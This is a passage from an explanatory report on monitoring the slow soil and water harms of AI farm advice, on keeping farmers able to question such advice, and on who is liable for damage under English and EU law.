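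These teams have already done the expensive work of recruiting and randomising farmers, so adding soil samples from some of the fields would cost relatively little. They could still take a baseline, since soil carbon hardly changes in a year. PxD's *Assessing the Impact of Leaf Color Charts on Cotton Farmers* describes a trial in India that did take soil samples and record each plot's location before assigning 1,253 farmers to groups. PxD, a non-profit that runs advice services, has posted no results yet, but a team could return to those plots in ten years.

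The English wheat trials measured one environmental effect of AI advice, nitrous oxide emissions. At one site, emissions averaged 59% higher on the plots that followed the AI's advice, even though those plots received less nitrogen. But the trial had only six plots per treatment and the results varied very widely, so it could reliably detect only a difference larger than the total emissions under standard practice. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the advice raised or lowered emissions. Changes in soil carbon are even harder to detect.

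### How long a carbon loss stays hidden

Suppose that the topsoil of a field holds 50 tonnes of carbon per hectare and loses 0.2 tonnes a year. Samples from different spots typically differ from the field's average by 7.5 tonnes. Someone takes n samples at random spots, comes back years later and takes n more at new random spots. The smallest change they can reliably detect is

D = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

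where σ is the spread between samples, here 7.5 tonnes. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size D. The 2 under the root is there because both rounds have sampling error. With 20 samples in each round,

D = 2.8 × 7.5 × √(2/20) = 6.6 tonnes

At 0.2 tonnes a year, the field takes 33 years to lose that much. Taking 100 samples per round is five times the work, but it lowers D to about 3 tonnes, which the field loses in 15 years, a little less than half the time.

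After ten years, the field has lost 2 tonnes of carbon. Two rounds of 20 samples would give a significant result only about 13% of the time, because the measured loss would have to be at least 4.6 tonnes, more than twice the true loss. So a vendor who finds "no significant change in soil carbon" after a few years has learned very little. If a critic does find a significant loss, it is probably an overestimate.

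The formula assumes that the samples are independent, the spread stays the same, the laboratory has no bias and the loss continues at a steady rate. The last assumption is optimistic. If the loss slows as in the carbon balance equation, with k at 0.02, losing 6.6 tonnes takes about 55 years.

Real fields can also vary more than this one. Ardö, Holm and Ljung (2026), in *Soil organic carbon assessment in perennial agriculture*, took samples at 72 points on 20 hectares in southern Sweden before planting half of the land with Kernza, a perennial grain. They calculated that 10 samples could detect a difference of about 15 tonnes per hectare, or a fifth of the carbon in the top 30 cm. This implies a spread of about 13 tonnes between samples. Their formula treats the starting value as exactly known, so comparing two rounds of 10 samples would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 22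 tonnes. They cite an average gain of about 0.5 tonnes a year from perennial crops compared with annual ones, and at that rate a gain that large would take more than 40 years. They concluded that reliable verification would take an unreasonable number of samples.

### Return to the same spots and pool many fields

Much of the sampling error comes from comparing different places. Returning to the same spots removes part of it, and the formula becomes

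D = 2.8 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between the first and second measurements at a spot. On the example field:

| Samples per round | New random spots | Same spots, ρ = 0.5 | Same spots, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.6 t, 33 years | 4.7 t, 23 years | 2.1 t, 11 years |
| 100 | 3.0 t, 15 years | 2.1 t, 11 years | 0.9 t, 5 years |

von Haden (2024), in *Paired resampling to detect field-level soil organic carbon stock change*, simulated this on a carbon map of a Wisconsin field where nothing had changed. With new random spots, the typical false change was 2.3 tonnes per hectare. Going back to within 10 m of the first spots cut it to 0.7 tonnes, which corresponds roughly to the last column of the table. At 50 m there was no improvement, so the sampler needs a good GPS receiver.

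The real benefit is probably smaller. The original samples were more than 25 m apart, so the map smooths over short-distance differences, and von Haden cites other work that found plenty of them. Taking several cores within a metre and mixing them would help. Fixed sampling spots also make cheating easier, because a farmer who is paid for carbon could spread manure on them.

Control fields show whether the advice caused a loss, but they also make the loss harder to detect because they add their own sampling error to the comparison. This multiplies D by √2. For one field and one control with 20 random samples each, the detectable difference rises from 6.6 to 9.4 tonnes.

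Pooling many fields is the best way around this. Bradford, Eash and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the feasibility of quantifying change in agricultural soil carbon stocks*, used dense samples from 45 fields to simulate measuring single fields and groups of fields. Estimates for single fields often showed marked gains or losses when carbon stocks had not changed. With about 30 fields and a sample for every 1.2 hectares, around 80% of the estimates of the average change were within 20% of the true figure. Adding control fields raised the number of samples needed, but a change of 3 tonnes in ten years could still be detected.

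The formula gives a similar answer. With 30 advised fields, 30 controls and 20 random spots in each, the detectable difference is 1.7 tonnes, or nearly nine years of loss at 0.2 tonnes a year. Returning to the same spots, with a correlation of 0.5, reduces the detectable difference to 1.2 tonnes, or six years of loss. These figures hold only if the advice affects every field about equally; otherwise, the study needs more fields. Pooling fields can show whether a system harms the soil on average, which is what a buyer or regulator needs to know, but it can't show a farmer what happened on one field.

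Sampling to a fixed depth can make soil appear to lose carbon when it has only become less dense. If ploughing lowers the soil's density from 1.4 to 1.3 grams per cubic centimetre, a core of the same depth contains 7% less soil. The measurements would then show a false loss of about 3.6 tonnes of carbon, equal to 18 years of the real loss. The Environmental Defense Fund (2024) therefore recommends comparing equal masses of soil instead of equal depths.

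Sampling only the topsoil can mislead too. Researchers who resampled 205 Chinese cropland sites after four decades found that the upper soil had gained carbon while the deeper soil had lost it (*Carbon gain in upper but loss in deeper cropland soils across China*). Laboratories may also give different results, which is why Even (2024) compared them in a blind test. A monitoring team should stay with one laboratory and store part of every sample, so that it can analyse old and new soil together.

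### Signals that change sooner

Other measurements respond faster than total carbon. The times below are rough and come from general agronomy, not from trials of AI advice:

| Signal | Time to respond | How well it predicts later harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen surplus | One harvest | Well for the amount at risk, less well for how much reaches water |
| Nitrate in drains and shallow wells | Weeks to a few years | Very well for deeper groundwater |
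| Soil acidity (pH) | 3 to 10 years | Well, except on soils that contain lime |
| Infiltration (how fast water soaks in) | One season, or a single pass of a heavy machine | Fairly well for run-off and erosion, but readings vary a lot |
| Active carbon | 2 to 5 years | Fairly well for the direction of total carbon, poorly for the amount |
| Groundwater level | Months | Very well once the trend has lasted several years |
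| Ground cover | Immediately | Well for erosion, poorly for everything else |

Nitrogen surplus is the most useful of these for fertiliser advice, because a farm can calculate it from its own records:

surplus = nitrogen in fertiliser and manure + nitrogen fixed by legumes − nitrogen in the harvest

At the English site where the AI's plots received 220 kg of nitrogen per hectare, those plots yielded 6.28 tonnes of wheat per hectare. At 15% moisture, that is 5,338 kg of dry grain, of which 12.9%, or 689 kg, was protein. Wheat protein contains 1 kg of nitrogen in every 5.7 kg, so the harvest removed 121 kg of nitrogen and left a surplus of 99 kg. The same calculation for the company's plots gives a surplus of 168 kg.

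The advice therefore cut the nitrogen surplus by about 40%. But 99 kg is still high, and about twice the surplus under the AI's advice at that farm the year before, on a different field. A system judged only on how much it cuts the surplus compared with usual practice can look good while leaving a lot of nitrogen that could leach. It is better to average the surplus over several years, because soil can store nitrogen from one season to the next. A surplus that stays below zero is also a warning, because the crop is using up the soil's reserves.

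Even a little leaching can pollute water. If 200 mm of water drains from a field in winter, 23 kg of leached nitrogen per hectare is enough to bring that water to 50 mg of nitrate per litre, the European limit for drinking water. Samples from field drains can show this within one winter, while samples from a deep well may not show it for decades.

A rise in acidity is easier to detect than a loss of carbon. Suppose pH typically varies by 0.2 units between samples and is falling by 0.5 units every 20 years, a rate within the range measured in China. Two rounds of 20 samples each can detect a change of about 0.18 units, so the fall would show up after about seven years. Both rounds must be taken at the same time of year, because pH also shifts with the season and recent fertiliser. On soils that contain natural lime, pH can stay level for decades while the lime is used up, and then fall quickly.

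Active carbon is the part of soil carbon that reacts with dilute potassium permanganate, and it partly reflects the material that microbes decompose quickly. The carbon balance equation shows why it changes first. Suppose a fast pool decays at 20% a year and a slow pool, containing the rest of the carbon, at 2%. The farmer then starts selling the straw, which cuts the carbon input to both pools by a quarter. After three and a half years, the fast pool is 12.5% smaller and the slow pool less than 2% smaller. The test doesn't fully isolate the fast pool, so it is better for comparing advised and control fields than for estimating tonnes of carbon.

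### What satellite maps can show

Satellite maps of soil carbon aren't accurate enough to track one field, so they can't replace digging for soil samples. In *Winter wheat improves soil carbon sequestration with reduced gains in warmer climates*, Giannarakis, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues (2025) used soil carbon maps of Lithuanian farmland that a neural network had produced from satellite images. The maps explained 51% of the variation in soil carbon, which the researchers say is comparable to other maps on this scale.

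At that accuracy, the typical error is about 70% of the typical difference between places. If carbon varies by 15 tonnes per hectare across a region, the error is about 10 tonnes, which equals 50 years of loss in the example. Some of the error may be the same every year and cancel out when maps from different years are compared. But each yearly map combined three years of bare-soil images, so maps for neighbouring years share much of their data. Giannarakis and colleagues warn that this limits what short-term changes can show.

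They also had no carbon data from before 2018. Their finding that wheat rotations generally increase soil carbon comes from comparing fields, after adjusting for climate, clay content and other differences. If farmers tend to grow wheat on soil that is already richer in carbon, some of the apparent gain was there before they planted it. A vendor who compares customers' fields with other fields on such a map has the same problem.

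Satellites are much better at measuring visible things, such as ground cover and crop growth. They might also help to choose sampling spots, though they didn't in the Swedish field, where carbon did not differ significantly between zones based on satellite measurements of plant growth.

### A monitoring plan

A buyer or public agency could recruit 60 farms willing to use the system and choose 30 at random to receive it, while the other 30 carry on as usual. Many programmes give the control group the advice after a year or two, which is long enough to measure yield but far too short to measure changes in soil. If the control farmers won't wait ten years for the advice, each advised field can keep a few permanent strips under usual practice instead. Effects on groundwater have to be measured by comparing whole districts.

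Before the advice starts, the team should record the locations of 20 spots in each field and sample the soil there to at least 60 cm, in separate layers. It should measure carbon, density and pH in each layer, and active carbon and infiltration at the surface. Two sources offer good models for resampling later. *Key soil attributes and land-management dataset for Australian agroecosystems* describes how researchers returned to 308 farm sites about 13 years after the first survey and, at most sites, took soil from ten random points within a 25 m square. The American protocol *USDA LTAR Common Experiment measurement* combines surface samples with deeper cores every ten years.

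The team also needs a log of what the system recommended and what the farmer did. In one season, Wang and colleagues recorded 18 occasions that led to a proposed change in the advice, and 17 came from practical matters such as waterlogged ground, machinery, budgets or protein targets. Without a log, nobody can tell whether a change in the soil came from following the advice or departing from it. The log should include the software version, because the system will probably change many times in ten years.

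Measuring protects the soil only if the results change the advice. Farmers and researchers make a similar point in Morrison (2026), in *‘This is the end of the party now’*, as the EU puts its first Soil Monitoring Law into effect. The team should therefore agree on thresholds and responses before it sees any results. These are reasonable starting values for a temperate arable farm, but nobody has tested them as a set, and a local agronomist should adjust them:

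| Measure | Interval | Threshold | Change in the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen surplus | Every harvest | Three-year average above 80 kg/ha or below zero | Lower the nitrogen limit, or replace what the crop removes |
| Nitrate in drains | Monthly when drains run | Winter average above 50 mg per litre | Smaller early doses, cover crops |
| Ground cover | Monthly | Below 30% in the rainy season | Keep residues, sow a cover crop |
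| Groundwater level | Monthly | Lower than the year before, three years running | Limit total pumping in the district |
| pH | Every 3 years | Below 6.0, or down by 0.3 | Apply lime, reduce ammonium fertiliser |
| Active carbon and infiltration | Every 3 years | Average 15% worse than on control fields | Keep straw, plough less, keep machines off wet soil |
| Total carbon, all fields pooled | Years 5 and 10 | 1 tonne per hectare lower relative to controls | Change the objective or withdraw the advice |

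The carbon threshold is deliberately lower than the 1.2 tonnes that the study can reliably detect. Waiting for a conventional statistically significant result would favour continuing the advice, which is the riskier mistake because lost carbon takes decades to rebuild, while a farmer who stops selling straw can start again next year. Acting early will cause some false alarms, which the team can reduce by checking whether active carbon has fallen too and by taking a second set of samples before withdrawing the advice altogether.

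## Keep farmers able to question the advice

Under the monitoring plan above, a loss of soil carbon might take ten years to show up. Until then, farmers are best placed to notice a problem because they know what their fields used to yield. They can also refuse a recommendation, but this safeguard depends on them rejecting the right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Farmers over-rely on a system when they follow advice that their own knowledge or observations should have led them to reject, and under-use it when they ignore good advice.

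### Good harvests don't reveal slow damage

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in Chuzhou, China, sprayed about 10 hectares of sesame with a mixture that a chatbot had recommended to control weeds and pests. Most of the crop had withered by the next day. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, the mixture included fomesafen, a herbicide that is unsuitable for spraying over a whole field of sesame. Wu had been sceptical of AI at first, but came to depend on it after more than a year of good results.

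This was an expensive mistake, but Wu found out about it within a day. Slow damage doesn't show up that quickly, and a run of good harvests can make the farmer trust the advice that is causing the damage.

Suppose a farmer thinks it equally likely that an app's advice is sound, plainly wrong or slowly harmful. Sound advice produces a good harvest in 80% of years and plainly wrong advice in 30%. Slowly harmful advice also produces one in 80% of years, because the damage hasn't reached the crop yet. After five good harvests, the chance that the advice is plainly wrong has dropped from 33% to less than 1%. But the chance that it is slowly harmful has risen from 33% to about 50%, because good harvests are evidence only against plainly wrong advice. The farmer therefore can't conclude from these harvests that the app is probably safe for the soil.

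Harmful advice may even earn the farmer more than sound advice for a while, as plan A did for six years in the earlier example.

### How farmers stop checking

Accepting a single wrong recommendation, as Wu did, can be costly, but the farmer can still object to the next one.

A farmer can also stop scouting the crop and testing the soil because the app seems to cover both, and this affects every later decision. Suppose a field has a pH of 6.2 that falls by 0.025 a year, the rate used in the earlier example. After eight years it reaches 6.0, the threshold for liming in the monitoring plan. A farmer who tests every three years will find this out in year nine. Without testing, the farmer won't know that the field has reached the threshold, and an app that still has 6.2 on file won't flag it. No published study appears to have measured whether farmers who use AI advice scout or test less.

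Loss of skill takes the longest to develop. A farmer who hasn't judged a crop's nitrogen needs in ten years may no longer be able to, and a son or daughter who takes over the farm may never have learned. Either may then miss bad advice even when looking for it.

### Experiments in other professions

No published experiment appears to have tested how often farmers or agronomists can tell right AI advice from wrong. The closest evidence comes from social work and medicine.

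*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

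The best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But on the easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right by themselves, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

Caseworkers in the same experiment also used correct advice too little. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% correctly, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. Even the least accurate group of chatbots, which were right 53 to 73% of the time, improved accuracy by 8 points, so a mediocre adviser can still help people who would otherwise get half the answers wrong.

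The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the medical experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise gave only partial protection.

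Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that opening run contributed. Both studies also used errors that an expert could have recognised on the spot. A farmer judging advice that will damage the soil in 15 years has much less evidence to use. Over-reliance is therefore probably at least as common with slow harms. This is an inference, however, and farmers can inspect a field in ways that the caseworkers could not inspect a client.

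### What farmers say about AI advice

Surveys show what people think of the advice, but rarely whether it was right. 60 Decibels' *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports on a survey of 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat, done with the chatbot's maker, Digital Green. Of these users, 99% called its recommendations trustworthy, and 87% said they had no good alternative. About two-thirds said they had acted on the answer to a recent question, and 80% of those described an action that at least partly matched the advice.

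These farmers had good reason to listen, since 83% had never used such a service before. The survey did not check whether the advice was sound, so the figures could be excellent or worrying. Farmers also need to understand advice before they can question it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports a survey of over 800 users of AI advice, in which a third said that the information was not easy to understand. This was more common among farmers with less education.

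American growers were much warier in an older survey of 312 maize and soybean farmers in South Dakota. *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools* (Joosse, 2025) describes how the researchers grouped them by their concerns about decision software that uses machine learning. The largest group, 70%, were "apprehensive adopters", who worried mostly about data security, cost and their own lack of knowledge. Another 22% were highly concerned about everything, including whether they could trust the recommendations. Only 2% had few worries. The survey paper appeared in 2022, before chatbots became popular, and it measured opinions about software rather than what farmers did with its advice.

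Some of the contrast with Kenya is because the Kenyan survey covered people who had chosen to use the chatbot, so it mostly missed farmers who distrusted it.

### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known field study of farmers losing skill, published by the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone in 2007, describes cotton growers in the Warangal district of southern India who were rapidly switching between seed brands. Whole villages took up the same seed for a season or two, without any agronomic reason that Stone could find, because farmers were copying their neighbours instead of testing seeds themselves. He called this "deskilling" and blamed inconsistent results, seeds that farmers couldn't reliably identify, and new products that arrived faster than anyone could evaluate them.

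Stone did not test the same farmers' abilities before and after, and the study did not involve software. But an app whose developer changes the model several times a year creates similar conditions, because what a farmer learned last season about when to trust the app may no longer apply.

People may also learn the software's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports laboratory experiments in which volunteers who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. A farmer who has followed an app's excessive nitrogen rates for years might keep using them after deleting the app.

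Advice can also build skill. In the trial of phone advice for rice farmers in eastern India, farmers with access knew more about farming than those without. The leaf colour chart works only if the farmer looks at the leaves. Whether software builds or erodes farmers' skill probably depends on how much of the looking and deciding it leaves to them.

### Under-use may be the commoner problem

Farmers often ignore software. *Overcoming Barriers to the Adoption of Decision Support Systems* (2025), a survey of farmers and advisers in several European countries, describes pest-management tools as underused despite proven economic and environmental benefits. This underuse can harm soil and wildlife. Research cited in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (2025) found that such tools could halve fungicide use compared with spraying by the calendar, without increasing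 the risk of disease.

That paper and a later version, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, report an experiment by Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues with 250 German arable farmers. The farmers said how much they would pay for fungicide advice from a human adviser or an AI tool, given each one's past success rate. For most of them, the AI had to outperform the human by 11 to 30% to be worth as much. If it performed equally well, it had to cost 21 to 56% less.

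The exact figures are uncertain. The success rates were 85, 90 and 95%, so the AI never led by more than 10 percentage points, and most of the 11 to 30% range is an extrapolation. The payments were also hypothetical. Still, the direction of the result is clear, and it fits with what professional advisers want. The University of Vermont's *farm advisors trust their gut over algorithms now* describes a study of more than 2,000 North American crop advisers, who preferred tools that let them edit the recommendations and verify them in the field. They also preferred tools that needed little data entry to more accurate ones that needed a lot. Less data entry makes a tool easier to adopt, but it also removes some of the occasions for looking at the soil.

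Farmers also ignore human experts, including about harms that develop slowly. The Western Producer's *Farmers have many reasons for ignoring expert advice* describes Canadian growers who plant canola far more often than almost all agronomists recommend. Short rotations bring in more money now but let diseases build up in the soil.

Smallholders who have no other adviser are more likely to rely too much on AI advice. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, reports that India has one public extension agent for about 1,150 farmers, and that government agents reach only 10% of farm households. In the main season of 2019, more than half of India's farm households got no technical advice from anyone. Large farms are 22 times as likely as those under a hectare to see a government officer. By contrast, large farms that already pay an agronomist are more likely to use AI advice too little.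 Morrison (2026), in *The first job AI found on farm?*, describes four large British farms that use AI mainly to organise their data and leave the decisions to people.

The same farmer can also make both mistakes. The review *Scale, trust, and the digital divide* finds that farmers may hesitate over a recommendation that contradicts their experience, even when it is based on good data. Farmers in the *Kissan-Dost* trial came to trust the chatbot partly because it confirmed their intuition. Checking advice against experience is a sensible way to catch errors that show up quickly, but it works poorly for slow harms because much of the damage comes from practices that farmers already consider normal. A farmer might readily accept advice to apply the usual heavy dose of nitrogen and reject advice to stop selling straw.

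### What might help

**Stating uncertainty.** Wu's chatbot displayed a warning that its answers might be wrong and needed checking, according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*. A warning that appears under every answer doesn't help the user decide which ones to check. Naming what is uncertain and how to settle it would be more useful, as in "your soil test is six years old, and a new one could change this dose by a third".

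The Nigerian trial by Chamberlin and colleagues should show whether farmers benefit from hearing about risk. In 60 villages the chatbot gives a single forecast of what fertiliser will earn, and in another 180 it gives a range of outcomes. Some of those 180 villages also get a short video about risk, and others get an investment game with real payoffs. The trial runs until the end of 2027 and covers harvest and price risks, but not soil risks.

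Showing people more information can make them follow more of an AI's advice without making them better at spotting its errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. With one display, people followed 67.8% of its correct advice and rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice. With a richer display, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. The share of good decisions still rose from about 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right. At the same rates, the richer display would lower that share if the advice were right less than 47% of the time. A farm advice system could easily be right about this season's profit 90% of the time and about the soil much less often.

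Adjusting the explanation to the user's level of trust may work better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Giving reasons for the advice when trust was low, and reasons against it when trust was high, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. A farmer may most need to hear the best argument against a recommendation after several good harvests, when trust in the system is likely to be high.

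The system should at least calculate a recommendation's long-term effect and show it to farmers beside this season's. No published test appears to have measured whether seeing both changes what farmers choose. However, Moxnes (2009), in *Are advice adhered to?*, notes that people in laboratory experiments widely misjudge systems that change in nonlinear ways, so a farmer told only that soil carbon is falling by 0.5% a year may not realise what that means in 20 years.

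In *The potential of AI decision support to improve farmers’ risk assessment*, Massfeller (2025) planned an experiment that would vary the information farmers receive and how soon the outcome arrives, to find the combination that makes them most willing to follow the advice. This is useful where farmers underuse advice, but following a bad recommendation would also count as a success.

Asking farmers for their own observation before showing them the AI's advice may help them question it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with incorrect support from an AI system. They were more accurate when they had to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) goes further, arguing for combining independent human and AI judgements so that neither influences the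 other.

Good extension officers already question farmers and listen before advising, as about 30 of them from seven countries told Davis and colleagues. An app could likewise ask what dose the farmer had planned and why. A farmer who has never checked for slow harms has no independent judgement of them, so the app needs to ask about things the farmer can check, such as the date of the last pH test, the depth of water in the well, or whether rain now stands on ground where it used to soak in.

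A check strip is part of a field that the farmer leaves untreated. If Wu had sprayed one strip a day early, he would have lost only that strip. The teams in the Nebraska contest could also have learned from unsprayed strips that their insecticide wasn't paying for itself.

A strip left without nitrogen can reveal a decline in the soil that is hard to see in the rest of the field. On the illustrative wheat field, the crop yields 5 tonnes per hectare without fertiliser and 8.10 with the most profitable dose. If the soil deteriorates until the unfertilised yield is 4.5 tonnes, the strip's yield falls by 10%, but by the same equation the fertilised yield falls by only 2%, which is too little to notice. Comparing the strip with the rest of the field each year removes some of the effect of the weather. The farmer should move the strip every year, because soil that never receives nitrogen will deteriorate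 faster than the soil around it.

On a 12 by 100 metre strip, this farmer would harvest about 0.37 tonnes less grain a year. Savings on fertiliser would reduce the loss to the value of about a quarter of a tonne. There are good methods for running experiments on working farms, and *Decision Support From On-Field Precision Experiments* (Maxwell, Hegedus and colleagues, 2022) describes some of them. Nobody appears to have tested whether a check strip makes farmers better at rejecting bad advice.

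**Referring the question to a person.** *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pest advice system for Ghana in which a local extension officer checks the AI's draft before the farmer sees it. In a questionnaire, 36 farmers said that this check raised their trust. Their answers don't show that the officers caught errors, and trained people often approve wrong suggestions, as the caseworkers and radiologists did.

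The system also stores approved answers and reuses them for similar cases with the same crop, pest and growth stage. In a simulated test, it reused a stored answer for 60% of questions. This saves the officer time, but the system doesn't consider the soil's history when it matches cases. An officer might approve a spray that is harmless once, and the system could then repeat it until the pest becomes resistant.

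Officers have little time, so the system has to be selective about which questions it refers to them. If each of 1,150 farmers asked one question a week and the system referred 5% of the questions, their officer would have 58 extra cases a week. At Kenya's ratio of one officer to about 5,000 farmers, the officer would have 250. *Maintaining User Trust Through Multistage Uncertainty Aware Inference* (2024) describes a tool for Indian cotton farmers that can decline to answer when its confidence is low, but a system may have high confidence in advice that causes slow damage. It should therefore also refer decisions that are hard to reverse or that repeat every year, such as drilling a well or giving up a rotation.

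To keep the officers alert, a programme could occasionally give them a deliberately wrong recommendation to see whether they notice, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests. The drill must end before anyone buys or sprays anything, so it is safest to run it on a training day.

### Rewriting a fertiliser message

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) gives an example of usefully specific advice for rice: "apply 120 kg of Urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting". This is much better than telling a farmer to fertilise appropriately, but it could mean 120 kg in total or 120 kg each time. Urea is 46% nitrogen, so the total is either 55 or 110 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The farmer also can't tell from the message whether the crop needs the urea.

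A better version would begin by asking the farmer to compare the leaves with a colour chart. If they are too pale, the farmer would then receive this:

> You said your rice leaves are paler than the chart. Spread 27 kg of urea on your 0.4-hectare field today, or after the rain if a storm is coming. Check the leaves again in ten days before you spread any more. This dose is a safe start, but the total for the season is uncertain because your soil test is five years old. Doubling the dose would probably add little grain this year. If you doubled it every year, your soil could slowly turn acid and more nitrogen would run into the stream. Build a low mud bank around one corner, five steps square, and put no urea there. At harvest, compare that corner with the rest of the field. To speak to your extension officer, press 1.

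The dose (67 kg per hectare) and the ten-day wait come from the Bangladeshi leaf chart trial, and the other details are invented. The mud bank keeps urea, which dissolves in the rice field's standing water, from drifting into the untreated corner.

The new message is much longer, which is a drawback. Some of the Kenyan farmers complained to 60 Decibels that FarmerChat's answers were too long or complex. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), twelve crop scientists scored AI advice for Japanese rice growers partly on whether a busy farmer could take it in during a work break. The service could send the first paragraph with every dose and the rest once a season, with a recording for people who don't read easily.

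Nobody has tested this message. A service could start by showing farmers both versions on paper, with a sensible dose in some cases and an excessive one in others. The better version would help more farmers reject the excessive dose without putting them off the sensible one.

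## Decide who answers for slow damage

Even careful farmers and extension officers will miss some slow damage, and somebody has to pay for it. When Wu's sesame withered overnight, he knew which spray had killed it and which chatbot had recommended it. But damage that takes ten years to appear usually has several causes, and neighbours and whoever farms the land next bear part of the cost.

### One polluted well

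Suppose an app recommends 267 kg of nitrogen per hectare on the illustrative wheat field, 50 kg more than the most profitable rate, and the farmer follows it for ten years. The excess leaves about 46 kg more surplus nitrogen per hectare in the soil each year. If half of that leaches in 200 mm of winter drainage, it adds about 50 mg of nitrate to each litre of drainage water, which by itself equals the European limit for drinking water.

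A neighbour's household well gets 30% of its water from under this field, so the excess has added 15 mg per litre to the well. If the well now contains 62 mg per litre, it would have contained 47 mg without the excess, so the advice has pushed it over the limit.

Now suppose three farms followed the same app, and each added 15 mg to a well that would otherwise contain 40 mg. The well contains 85 mg, and if any one farm had added nothing, it would still contain 70 mg. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions. Each farmer can truthfully answer that the well would have been over the limit anyway.

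The software firm can't give that answer, because its advice added 45 mg and the well would have been safe without it. A shared app can therefore make the cause easier to establish than it is in ordinary farm pollution, provided somebody kept a record of what the app recommended. Chemistry is little help, because isotope tests can often distinguish manure from synthetic fertiliser but not one farm's fertiliser from another's.

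### From the farmer to the state

**The farmer** spread the fertiliser and is the easiest person to sue. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), Britain's House of Lords cleared a tannery whose solvent had seeped into a borehole, because nobody could have foreseen the pollution. A farmer would struggle to use that defence, since farmers have known for decades that nitrate leaches. Following professional advice is some evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't excuse breaking a legal limit on fertiliser.

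**An adviser** who approved the dose owes the farmer reasonable skill. Courts generally compare advisers with competent colleagues, so 267 kg would hardly look negligent in a district where most agronomists recommend 260. The farmer may also discover the damage too late to sue. In England, a negligence claim over hidden damage to property generally expires 15 years after the careless act.

**The software firm** chose the objective and the time horizon, and it may be the only party that can see the same excess on thousands of farms. Its contract usually limits what customers can claim. If the app uses someone else's language model, **the model supplier** has a good defence when the firm instructed the model to maximise yield, but a weaker one when the model made up the dose.

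**The state** sets the fertiliser rules, monitors groundwater and sometimes runs the app. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint from a water association, a municipality and the owner of a household well in Burgenland, Austria. It held that people like them can demand stronger measures against farm nitrate when the level in groundwater exceeds 50 mg per litre or may soon do so, without having to prove which farm caused it. Such measures can reduce the pollution, but they don't compensate the well's owner.

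A later owner of the field has a weaker claim than the neighbour, because someone who buys land with acidified soil can usually claim only from the seller, and only if the seller misled them. Testing the soil before buying is cheaper and more reliable than suing afterwards.

### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of the area they are used in, such as employment or law enforcement. The law firm Arthur Cox's list of these areas does not include farming, and the duties now start only on 2 December 2027.

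A system can also be high-risk if it affects the safety of a regulated product, such as a tractor, that needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include AI that targets pesticide spraying as a possible example, because it could endanger people nearby. They normally exclude yield forecasting and irrigation optimisation on a drone or robot, unless a failure could endanger health or property. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

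A stand-alone fertiliser app is therefore almost certainly not high-risk, because it isn't part of a regulated machine. The guidelines also mainly cover failures and malfunctions, whereas the app that polluted the well may have worked as its developer intended. A chatbot's provider must still make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Even for high-risk systems, the Act's minimum period for keeping automatic logs is six months, which is far too short for damage that takes ten years to appear.

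The new Product Liability Directive is more relevant. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Under the directive, people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. The text published by Lexaris counts software, including AI systems, as a product, however the firm supplies it.

Several limits make the directive a poor fit for slow damage. Only natural persons can claim, according to the European Parliament's summary, so a farming company or a water utility can't. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes. A wheat field is therefore normally excluded, but a neighbour's household well may be covered, and so may a well that supplies both a farmhouse and its cattle.

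The right to compensation also generally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If the well becomes undrinkable in year eleven, the owner may be too late to claim. A substantial modification of the software restarts the ten years, which could help the owner because advisory apps change often. The period is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but not for slow damage to property.

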